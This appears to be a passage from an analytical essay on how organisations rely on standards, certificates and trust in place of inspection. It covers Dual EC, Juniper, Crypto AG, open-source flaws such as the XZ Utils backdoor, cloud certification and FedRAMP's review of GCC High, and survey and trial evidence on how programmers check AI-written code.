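The standard's authority explains more of why organisations used the algorithm. Most developers follow standards because reading the research takes too long. NIST told Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers and would not withdraw the algorithm. Following NIST also protected managers from blame, and Anderson had already given this as a reason why managers knowingly buy second-rate products from big suppliers. Most customers further down the supply chain didn't know which generator their products contained, and in 2014 NIST had to advise buyers to ask their suppliers.

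Within days of the newspaper reports, NIST recommended against using Dual EC. *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) noted that RSA warned developers on 19 September 2013 not to use the generator, which was RSA's own default. NIST dropped it from a draft of the standard in April 2014, and Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) announced the final version without it. The mathematics had not changed since 2007, but suppliers could no longer cite NIST in their defence.

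The harm to users is unknown. Many products that offered Dual EC used another generator by default. Threatpost reported that the cryptographer Ron Rivest, a member of the panel that advised the official review, thought that few people may have used Dual EC and that the considerable damage was to NIST's credibility. Even so, NIST kept its position as a source of international encryption standards. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, found that no credible alternative had emerged almost a decade later. They attribute this to NIST's response as well as the lack of competitors, so dependence is only part of the reason.

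### The altered constant at Juniper

Juniper Networks sold firewalls that companies and the US government used to encrypt traffic between their offices. In 2008 it added Dual EC to the firewalls' software, ScreenOS, using its own *Q*. In 2013 Juniper assured customers that this was safe, because a second generator processed Dual EC's output before anything else used it.

*Where Did I Leave My Keys?* describes how outside researchers later found that the second generator never ran. Two parts of the program shared a loop counter, and the first left it at a value that ended the second's loop before it began. The software therefore sent out raw Dual EC output. The 2008 release had also increased the length of the random numbers that the firewalls sent unencrypted, from 20 bytes to 32, and an attacker needs about 26. Juniper has never explained these changes or how it chose its *Q*.

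In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code, replaced *Q* with another constant, and changed the answer that the self-test expected. Whoever knew the matching secret number could then decrypt customers' traffic. Juniper discovered the change in an internal code review and announced it in December 2015. Its first repair put back the old *Q*. It promised to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

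No test of the firewalls' output could have exposed the change, because the numbers looked as random as before. Reading the code could have exposed it, but several experienced researchers who knew that the routine probably had a bug missed it at first. The accredited laboratory had certified ScreenOS based on its second generator, without noticing that the generator never ran.

### A cipher company owned by spies

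Buyers who could afford experts did no better with Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In February 2020 the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies rigged many of its machines so they could read customers' messages. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

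Crypto AG's Swiss address reassured buyers, as brand names do in Akerlof's account, and customers had no bad experience to make them doubt it because the machines encrypted and decrypted perfectly well. Even suspicion didn't always stop them from buying. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months, but according to the CIA's history, as quoted by the *Post*, it resumed buying from the company almost immediately.

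### Does open source solve the problem?

Open-source software, a commonly proposed solution, removes the seller's monopoly on information because anyone may read the code. But three well-known faults in open-source libraries show that people may have access to code for years without examining it.

| Fault | In released software | Who found it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, in OpenSSL | March 2012 to April 2014 | A Google engineer who was auditing the code and, independently, staff at the security firm Codenomicon who were improving a testing tool |
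| Log4Shell, in Log4j | September 2013 to December 2021 | A member of Alibaba's cloud security team, who reported it privately |
| XZ Utils back door | February to March 2024 | A Microsoft engineer who was investigating slow logins |
| For comparison: the altered constant in Juniper's closed software | August 2012 to December 2015 | Juniper, in an internal code review |

OpenSSL encrypts traffic for a large share of websites. One of its features lets a computer send a short message, state its length, and ask the other side to echo it. The software didn't check the stated length, so someone could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever lay next in the other computer's memory, which might include passwords or secret keys. One volunteer wrote the code and one colleague reviewed it. The project had a single full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations,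 although some of the world's richest companies depended on it.

Log4j records events in programs written in Java. Because of a feature that its volunteers added in 2013, a specially written message could make Log4j fetch and run a program from an attacker's computer. Sometimes the attacker only had to type the message into a chat window. The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2022 that a focused security review in 2013 might have caught the problem, but the volunteers didn't have the resources for one.

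In both cases, thousands of firms could have paid for a review, but each had a reason to leave it to the others. Suppose a review costs $200,000 and would save each of 10,000 firms an expected loss of $1,000. The review is worth $10 million to the firms together, but no single firm would spend $200,000 to save $1,000. After Heartbleed, a group of large technology companies agreed to fund OpenSSL and similar projects through the Linux Foundation. The code had been just as open before Heartbleed, but the companies had now seen how much damage a fault could do.

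A well-funded defender can still miss the fault that an attacker finds. Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one a year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only 1 per cent. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, apparently a slip.) The defender does better if one repair removes many bugs at once, or if the part of the program that matters for security is small.

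Someone using the name Jia Tan sabotaged XZ Utils, a set of tools for compressing files. Jia Tan made useful contributions for over two years, while other accounts, probably false, pressed the overworked volunteer in charge to accept help. After gaining the ability to publish releases, Jia Tan put a back door in two of them that let the holder of a secret key run commands on some Linux computers. Jia Tan disguised most of the malicious code as test data. The instruction that activated it was in the release files but not in the public code repository, so a volunteer who read only the repository would have missed it.

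Andres Freund, the Microsoft engineer, was measuring the speed of a database, not auditing XZ Utils, when he noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. The back door had reached only test versions of most of the affected Linux systems, so his discovery probably prevented a great deal of harm. The discovery depended on luck, but also on openness, because he could trace the delay through other people's code without asking permission. Since the saboteur seemed to be one of the people running the project, Freund took his evidence to the Linux distributors rather than to the project.

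## Cloud services: certificates in place of inspection

Freund could trace the slow logins to XZ Utils because the software was on his own machine and he could read its source code. Cloud customers usually have neither advantage. The provider owns the computers, employs the people who maintain them and decides when to change the software. It also decides whether customers get records of who has opened their files.

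Customers get a contract and some certificates instead. The contract divides responsibility for security. Typically the provider looks after the buildings, machines and core software, while the customer decides who may have an account and which files outsiders can see. If an intruder gets in through the provider's part, the contract usually caps the compensation, so the customer bears much of the harm.

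A cloud provider with a million customers could hardly let each one inspect its service, so an outside assessor examines it and the customers rely on the result.

### What the certificates cover

| | SOC 2 report | ISO 27001 certificate | FedRAMP authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used by | Mostly companies, especially in North America | Companies worldwide | US federal agencies |
| Who examines the provider | An accounting firm | A certification body | An assessment firm, then government reviewers |
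| Who pays the outside examiner | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| Main question | Do the provider's safeguards meet a set of criteria? | Does the provider manage its security risks systematically? | Does the service meet the government's list of requirements? |
| What it can miss | Subcontractors the provider leaves out; customers' own mistakes | Flaws in the product; offices and services outside the stated scope | Weaknesses the list does not cover |

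In a SOC 2 examination, the provider describes its system and the safeguards it has chosen, such as a rule that a manager must approve every new account. A Type 1 report covers the design of these safeguards on one date. For a Type 2 report, accountants also test whether staff followed them over several months, for instance by picking 25 new accounts and checking whether a manager approved each one. Both types of report must cover security, but the provider decides whether to add other subjects, such as privacy.

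ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To be certified, a company must list its risks, decide how to treat them and give reasons for any standard safeguard it omits. The certificate lasts three years, with smaller audits in between. A company can do all this well and still sell software with a serious flaw that nobody has noticed.

Suppliers often need these documents to win business, as Inc. noted in its coverage of Delve, a start-up that promised to use AI to get companies through the process in days. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, accused the company in *Delve* (2026) of fabricating evidence and using audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. Delve's chief executive denied the allegations, according to Infinity Compliance. Whether or not they are true, a supplier that wants a certificate only to satisfy its customers has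 little reason to pay for a stricter examination. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that if certificates prove flawed, liability may fall on the companies that relied on them.

The US government created FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, in 2011 so that each agency would not have to examine the same cloud service from scratch. Its requirements draw on a NIST catalogue of safeguards and are strictest for the most sensitive data. It comes closest of the three schemes to an inspection, because government experts can question the provider after the hired assessors have finished.

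### The theft of officials' email

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The hackers broke into the accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

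When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, the company issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The hackers had obtained one of these keys and used it to sign their own tokens. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But that year it stopped replacing such keys by hand, because the process had contributed to a large outage, and it had not yet automated the job. Staff received no alert that an old key was still valid. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, but a programming flaw let it open organisations' accounts too, so the hackers could access essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

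The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft. The department's security staff had written their own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", based on a log of mailbox access. They had that log only because the department paid for a more expensive licence. British victims had no such log, so the UK's cyber security agency struggled to verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

The Board concluded that the theft was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other large providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, keeps a record of many of the tokens it issues, so a forged token has no matching record. Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations but could not establish how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 it published a probable cause, soon realised that it had no evidence for it, and left the statement uncorrected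 until March 2024. Until then, its customers were judging their own risks from a mistaken account.

The American news organisation ProPublica later reported that FedRAMP had authorised the version of Microsoft's cloud that the hackers entered. But the Board found that the government's requirements did not consistently include sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens. As with Dual EC, a product could meet the official requirements and still contain a serious weakness.

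### Five years of questions about GCC High

Microsoft sells US agencies and defence contractors a more restricted service, Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), for their most sensitive unclassified data. In March 2026 ProPublica reported how FedRAMP came to authorise it, based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department was the first to approve GCC High. It approved the service and began using it in early 2020, after an assessment firm hired by Microsoft had examined it and the department had done its own evaluation. FedRAMP received the application that April. Its rules allowed agencies to use the service during the review, and its public marketplace listed GCC High as "in process".

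FedRAMP's reviewers asked for data flow diagrams, which show how data travels between servers and where the system encrypts and decrypts it. Microsoft said drawing them for every service in GCC High would be too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with email. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where encryption and decryption took place. The reviewers supplied a template, but the diagrams they got back never had the detail they wanted. Members of the team said Amazon and Google routinely provided that level of detail.

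Microsoft paid two assessment firms in turn, Coalfire and Kratos. A former reviewer said that in 2020 both had privately told FedRAMP that it was difficult or impossible to get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP encouraged such private warnings because it knew that assessors might not want to criticise a paying client openly. Kratos nevertheless recommended the service. It told ProPublica that it would never approve a product it could not fully examine, and that Microsoft had supplied all the required diagrams. (Experiments on how to pay auditors, discussed later, bear on whether such arrangements affect their findings.)

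In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical meetings, FedRAMP's interim director ended the process and told Microsoft it would have to start again. At a meeting that December, the Justice Department's chief information officer took Microsoft's side. A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in the summer of 2024 with a different team, which set the diagrams aside and looked at other evidence. The team got through only two of the many services, email and the meeting software Teams, and found fundamental problems, including with how promptly Microsoft fixed weaknesses. It reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

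FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024. By then other federal agencies had adopted it, as had defence contractors such as Boeing. The reviewers gave their reason in the summary: "Not issuing an authorization would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". Government oversight would continue under the terms. A cover report contained a list of the deficiencies, a warning about unknown risks, and advice that agencies study the documents carefully and take their questions to Microsoft.

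Microsoft disputes much of this account. It told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so each provider had to guess how much detail to include. *Built on Trust* (Lorimer, 2026), a public reply by a Microsoft vice-president, calls the reporting flawed and the review "comprehensive and exhaustive". It adds that FedRAMP authorisations normally include a plan for dealing with remaining problems.

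The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, did not answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High. It said the programme had since been reformed, and that its job is to ensure agencies have enough information to judge the risks, "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". A 2024 White House memo, published by FedRAMP, had described a more demanding role, in which the programme "can analyze and validate the security claims" of providers. By March 2026 FedRAMP had about two dozen employees, and many agencies lack the staff to do a thorough review themselves.

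ProPublica reported no theft of data from GCC High, and missing diagrams do not prove that the encryption is faulty. But users had not learned from the review that engineers in China had helped to maintain the service. The Justice Department, which barred foreigners from such work, discovered this in 2025 from ProPublica's reporting. Microsoft acknowledged that its written security plan for the department had not mentioned foreign engineers, but said it had told officials about them before 2020. It has since ended the practice.

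ProPublica obtained a similar plan for the Defense Department. Under the plan, screened staff would escort "non-screened personnel", but the document did not mention that some of those personnel were in China. An assessor who compared the plan with the requirements might have found nothing wrong.

### Why it is hard to leave

The economist W. Brian Arthur published the standard model of lock-in in 1989. In a simple version, organisations choose one after another between two services, A and B. Half of them naturally value A at 10 and B at 6, the other half do the reverse, and the two kinds arrive in random order. Each existing user of a service adds 1 to its value for the next organisation, because more people know how to use it and more products work with it.

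At first everyone chooses their natural favourite. But if A gets five users ahead, someone who prefers B does better with A, since 6 plus the extra 5 is more than 10. From then on everyone chooses A. One of the services gets five users ahead after an average of 25 choices, and chance alone determines which.

The winner can also be the worse service in the long run. In another of Arthur's examples, one technology starts with a value of 10 and gains 0.1 with each user, while its rival starts at 4 and gains 0.3. Each adopter in turn chooses the first technology, although the rival would have been better once it had more than 30 users. Economists disagree about how often this happens. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, but Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence that another layout was faster is weak.

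Arthur's model doesn't include customers who switch from one service to another. In practice, switching costs can keep existing customers where they are even if new customers choose something else. Suppose a department learns that the expected loss from its cloud service is $4 million higher than from a rival's. Had it known this at the outset, it would have chosen the rival, but if moving its files and retraining its staff would cost $10 million, it will stay.

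An organisation may also stay because it believes the service is good. One way to tell whether it stays for this reason or because of the expense of moving is to ask what it would choose for a new office with no existing files. If it would choose the same service, it may think well of it, though the new office would also benefit from sharing a system with the old one. Bad news about the service can also change the organisation's belief quickly without making it cheaper to move.

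Both seem to have played a part in the spread of GCC High. Other agencies took the Justice Department's approval as a sign that the service met federal standards, as in an informational cascade. The department itself considered the cloud an improvement on its old data centres. FedRAMP's reviewers, however, did not think they had good evidence of the service's security. They authorised it largely because refusing would have disrupted the agencies using it, as the fourth premise predicts. This differs from the delegation lock-in Hila describes, where organisations can no longer sustain checking because their competitors have stopped doing it.

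Suppliers can add to switching costs deliberately. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, recalled that after a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, Microsoft promised the government $150 million in technical services and a free security upgrade. An earlier ProPublica investigation found that Microsoft intended the offer to bring in new revenue and shut out competitors, because agencies would find it cumbersome and costly to switch once the free period ended.

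### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described why societies often fail to control a technology in time. While it is new, they could change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive.

FedRAMP's position worsened in this way. In 2020 it could have refused GCC High with fairly little disruption, but it had only incomplete documents and no proof of a serious problem. In 2024 it had specific findings, but several agencies depended on the service.

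Yet the reviewers knew from the first year which information was missing, so the government was partly responsible for the dilemma. If the rules had limited GCC High to a small trial until Microsoft answered the questions, a refusal in 2024 would have been far less disruptive, and Microsoft would have had a stronger reason to answer. Collingridge recommended keeping decisions easy to reverse because nobody can foresee every harm. The drawback of a trial is that agencies would have had to keep running their old systems, which have security problems too.

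FedRAMP has since changed its process to move faster. The new version, 20x, assesses products partly by measured results instead of written descriptions. Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that the AI search company Perplexity had received the first certification under the full new rules at roughly the old "moderate" level. ChatGPT and a government version of Google's Gemini already had certifications from the pilot phase. FedRAMP said agencies were using pilot-certified products widely, but that it lacked data on how widely. If one of these products later fails a stricter review, FedRAMP will again have to weigh the finding against the disruption to existing users.

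### One update, 8.5 million crashes

A cloud provider can repair or introduce a fault for all its customers at once. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on customers' own computers but receives frequent updates over the internet. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a small file to help the software recognise a new kind of attack. The file called for 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing one, it read the wrong part of the computer's memory, and Windows crashed.

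Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers failed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the machines could not restart properly, and technicians had to repair them one at a time. Hospitals postponed appointments, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

CrowdStrike had checked the file with an automated tool, but the tool had a bug, and earlier tests had never used the 21st item. Customers had even less chance to catch the fault. Cautious ones had set the software to stay a version or two behind the latest release, but that setting did not apply to files of this kind. CrowdStrike's SOC 2 report and FedRAMP authorisation concerned its general procedures and could not show that a particular file was safe.

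A gradual release would have limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 per cent of those computers first and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. It has since adopted staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive such updates. However, computers still waiting for an update remain open to the attack it is meant to stop.

### Are large providers safer anyway?

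The best argument for relying on certificates is that running one's own servers may be worse. A large provider can employ hundreds of security specialists and repair a weakness everywhere within hours, while a small firm may have only one technician, who also has other duties. A cloud service could therefore be a sound choice even if it has been imperfectly examined.

Microsoft sells similar software as a cloud service and for customers to run themselves, so some attacks allow a fairly direct comparison. In early 2021 hackers broke into tens of thousands of organisations through flaws in Exchange Server, the email software that customers run on their own machines. The flaws did not affect Exchange Online, the cloud version. Weeks after Microsoft published fixes, a court allowed the FBI to remove the hackers' tools from hundreds of American servers whose owners had not done so. In July 2025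 attackers exploited flaws in customers' own copies of SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The cloud version was also unaffected.

The 2023 email theft suggests the opposite. A thief who steals a key from one company's server can usually read only that company's mail, but one stolen Microsoft key could open accounts worldwide. The Board's comparison with Google, Amazon and Oracle also suggests that large providers differ considerably in how well they protect customers, so size alone is a poor guide. Robert Joyce, a Board member, has credited Microsoft with a significant effort to improve since then (*Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024).

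In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, faster than Microsoft's engineers could fix them, according to a ProPublica report republished by Techdirt. The backlog probably strengthens the case for the cloud, since a customer with its own servers has to wait for the same repairs and then install them. The findings also show how many faults had survived years of use and annual audits.

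Nobody has good figures comparing the security of cloud services with that of organisations' own servers. Small firms may never notice a break-in to their servers, and the Board found that cloud providers do not always disclose weaknesses they can fix without their customers' help. Organisations that move to the cloud may also have been more careful to begin with. A fair test would follow similar organisations before and after the move and count the break-ins and the harm they caused.

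Average failure rates would still not show whether firms fail together. Suppose 1,000 firms run their own systems, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a year. About ten will fail in a typical year. If they all move to one provider with a 0.5 per cent chance of a failure that affects everyone, the average falls to five a year. Each firm has made a sensible choice, because it has halved its own risk. But about once in 200 years all 1,000 will fail on the same day, and their customers will have no alternative supplier.

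## AI coding tools: how much they are used, trusted and checked

Programmers can read every line that an AI coding tool writes, whereas cloud customers usually cannot inspect the service they use. So if AI-written code goes unchecked, secrecy is not the main reason. Most of the evidence on how programmers use and check these tools comes from surveys, often run by companies that sell products to programmers. A few experiments help show how reliable the survey answers are.

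### Who uses the tools

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, has surveyed programmers every year since 2011. Its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries, and 62 per cent of those who answered a question about AI tools viewed them favourably. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) adds that 73 per cent of people who use AI coding assistants or agents do so daily. The most common uses are writing code in areas the programmer already knows (67 per cent) and debugging (61 per cent). Only 20 per cent use AI to deploy, run or troubleshoot the production systems that customers depend on. This seems to reflect caution, since a mistake there does damage immediately, though much of the code that AI writes presumably reaches those systems later.

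Use of AI coding tools has clearly grown, though the figures depend on what the survey asked. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports that 44 per cent of programmers used AI in 2023 and 62 per cent in 2024. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) gives 76 per cent for 2024 and 84 per cent for 2025, but includes people who only planned to use AI.

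Stack Overflow also revised its survey in 2026, so part of any change from 2025 may come from the revisions. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that the survey used to ask about AI tools "in your development process" and now asks about AI "in your role at work". Someone who writes code by hand but drafts emails with a chatbot may now count as a user. The survey also stopped asking whether people were developers by profession, so Our World in Data instead counted those who create code as a primary part of their job.

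The respondents to Stack Overflow's survey are volunteers who mostly hear about it through the company's website, blog and mailing list. This could bias the results in either direction. Programmers who now ask a chatbot instead of visiting the site are less likely to see the survey, but among those who see it, people who like AI may be more willing to answer questions about AI. The number of responses fell from over 49,000 in 2025 to under 31,000 in 2026, and fewer than half of those people answered the question about trust.

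DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software teams, found even wider use. Salva (2025), a product director at Google, reported in *How are developers using AI?* that 90 per cent of nearly 5,000 technology professionals used AI, for a median of two hours a day. Salva wrote that 65 per cent relied on it heavily, but that figure combines the 37 per cent who chose "a moderate amount" with the 28 per cent who chose "a lot" or "a great deal".

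Businesses in other industries use AI much less. In December 2026 Fortune reported, in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, that a quarter of US businesses use AI according to Census Bureau survey figures, compared with more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms. These figures are not directly comparable with those from Stack Overflow and DORA, which count people, because the Census Bureau counts businesses, many of them very small.

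### What programmers mean by trust

In 2026 Stack Overflow asked how far people trusted the output of AI tools or agents in their work.

| When respondents trust AI output | Share of 14,304 |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
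| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow changed its survey question about trust in AI between 2025 and 2026, so the two results are not directly comparable. In 2025 it asked whether people trusted the accuracy of AI output, and 31 per cent did. In 2026 it asked in what circumstances they trusted it, added up every answer that expressed some trust, and called the total of 87 per cent a huge increase. A programmer who thinks AI is often wrong and checks everything could have expressed distrust in 2025 and chosen an answer counted as trust in 2026 without changing their mind.

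The 31 per cent is also puzzling, because in Stack Overflow's announcement of the 2025 results it is the share of programmers who *distrusted* AI's accuracy in 2024. That share had risen to 46 per cent by 2025. The two surveys therefore don't show that trust rose between 2025 and 2026, although it may have, since the tools improved a great deal.

O'Neill's remark that people with proof don't need trust applies to the largest group in the table, who are describing a preference for checking rather than trust. However, people who trust output they can easily verify do not necessarily verify it. About 23 per cent trust AI for many tasks without requiring easy verification or low risk.

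DORA's respondents were similarly divided. According to Salva, 24 per cent trusted AI a lot or a great deal, and 30 per cent trusted it a little or not at all. Yet nine in ten used it. Stack Overflow found that both use and distrust rose between 2024 and 2025. A programmer may reasonably use a tool they distrust if they can discard its bad suggestions.

### How much AI-written code gets checked

For its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), the software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 technology workers in October 2025 who had used AI in their jobs during the past year. They estimated that AI had written or significantly helped with 42 per cent of the code they contributed, and 58 per cent said that their team or company used AI for business-critical software. Yet only 48 per cent said they always checked AI-assisted code before committing it (recording it in the project).

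Sonar asked people how far they agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it". Of the respondents, 48 per cent agreed completely, 27 per cent agreed somewhat, 11 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed, and 14 per cent disagreed. Someone who somewhat agrees probably checks most of their code, but people may exaggerate how conscientious they are, and a check could mean anything from a quick glance to an afternoon of testing.

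Sonar reported trust in the same way. Its headline figure of 96 per cent who do not fully trust AI code includes everyone except the 4 per cent who completely agreed that they trusted it to be functionally correct. Few programmers would completely agree with that about a colleague's code either. Sonar (2026) describes itself as the leader in code review and verification, so it gains customers if companies believe they check too little.

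Other answers in Sonar's survey suggest why people skip checks. Thirty-eight per cent said AI-generated code took more effort to review than a colleague's, while 27 per cent said it took less. Sixty-one per cent agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. Such code takes more effort to check, and each check catches a smaller share of the faults. Both make checking less worthwhile under the rule for a single adopter.

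The reported effects fit the premise that benefits show early and faults show late. Seventy per cent said AI had improved their team's or company's time to market, but only 39 per cent reported a positive effect on defect rates and 34 per cent on security weaknesses. The rest did not necessarily see harm, since some may have noticed no difference and others may not have known whether there was one.

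*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. Only 26 per cent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones, and only 14 per cent said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated changes. AI agents review their own code at 47 per cent of respondents' organisations. Such a review will miss a fault if the agent makes the same mistake both times. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

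People in other jobs also leave most AI output largely unchanged. A survey by the research group Epoch AI found that workers used 66 per cent of AI outputs with at most minor revisions, including 6 per cent that they did not change at all. This is weak evidence of how much they check, because they may have read an output closely and found little or nothing to change.

The surveys also don't measure how many faults get past the people who do check. Researchers could measure this by putting known faults into AI-written changes and counting how many the reviewers catch, much as Kunar and colleagues did with mammograms. They could then repeat the test with fewer faults to find out whether vigilance fades in code review as it does in visual search.

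### When review becomes the slowest step

A coding agent can produce changes faster than people can read them. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague reviews before it joins the main code. Half of LeadDev's respondents said pull requests per programmer had risen by at least 25 per cent since they adopted AI tools. If a team reviews 25 per cent more changes in the same hours, each change gets a fifth less time. According to Kerner, 45 per cent called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

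JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found similar complaints in its 2026 report on the automated systems that build, test and release software. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that teams using AI found that the volume of generated changes slowed reviews and made reliability hard to assess, and that they had trouble tracking which changes AI had made. Nearly half of the organisations (48.8 per cent) used AI for at least one task connected with these systems, but only 8 per cent ran it directly within a build or test.

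DORA's 2025 findings also suggest that teams have had more success producing software than checking it. Salva reported a link between AI adoption and faster releases, but said making sure software works before it reaches users remained a challenge. In *AI is an Amplifier*, a talk on the same research, Harvey (2026) urged managers to deal with bottlenecks such as code review.

A slow review matters more to a firm with competitors. If a change took two days to write and half a day to review, skipping the review would cut the time to release by a fifth. If an agent writes the change in an hour and it then waits three days for a reviewer, skipping the review would remove nearly all the delay. The review itself may take no more work than before, but the temptation to skip it is much greater.

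Surveys by Atlassian, which sells project-management software, suggest that programmers find the net benefit hard to judge. Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* reports that 38 per cent of programmers said they saved any time with AI in 2024, and 99 per cent said so in 2025. In Atlassian (2025), a survey of 3,500 programmers and managers in six countries, the share saving more than ten hours a week was 68 per cent. A year later, the share saving at least ten hours had fallen to 26 per cent, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28 per cent noticed less friction in their work than before AI, and engineering leaders reported spending more time than programmers did on managing and correcting AI output.

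AI tools are unlikely to have become so much less useful between 2025 and 2026, when they were improving rapidly. Extra time spent on corrections may explain part of the fall. People may also have raised their standards or forgotten how long the work used to take, or Atlassian may have surveyed a different mix of people. Asking programmers how much time they save cannot settle the matter, which requires an experiment comparing similar tasks done with and without AI.

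### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran such an experiment between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 programmers who worked regularly on large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had five years' experience of their project, which contained more than a million lines of code.

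1. Each programmer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on that task. If they could, they were free to choose any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
3. They did the work, usually recording their screens, and submitted it for the project's normal review. They reported how long it took, including any changes the reviewer requested.
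4. At the end of the study, they estimated how much AI had affected their speed.

The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They had defined each task before the coin toss, so splitting a job into smaller pieces or writing longer code could not make AI look more productive. Becker and colleagues measured the percentage change in average completion time with AI compared to without it, adjusting for the forecast difficulty of each task. They also asked outside experts to predict the result.

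| Estimate | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast before the work | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

For a task that would take two hours without AI, using AI added about 23 minutes, though the programmers believed afterwards that it had saved them 24 minutes.

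The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they could not tell whether AI saved them time. One likely reason is that they did each task only once, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. The time a tool saves is therefore partly a credence quality, meaning one that users cannot fully judge even after using the tool.

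The screen recordings are among the few direct observations of how programmers check AI output. When they could use AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing requests to the AI, waiting for it and reading its output. They spent 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up that output, and 4 per cent waiting. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they kept. The pull requests were of similar quality with and without AI, so these programmers did not lower their standards to work faster. But their projects had unusually strict reviews, and a firm in a hurry might behave differently.

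Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that it could help them only a little. The projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked project knowledge that nobody had written down. The sample was too small to confirm any one of these reasons.

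Earlier experiments had found that AI saved time. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a complex programming task and found that those with AI took about 21 per cent less time, though with a wide margin of error. Both results may be right, because an engineer given a task has less to lose from following an AI's suggestions than one who knows a project thoroughly. Becker and colleagues thought that AI might greatly speed up small new projects or work on unfamiliar code, and that better tools might reverse their result.

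### Why the trial was hard to repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten now took 18 per cent less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the 47 new participants, the estimate was 4 per cent less, and the interval ran from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

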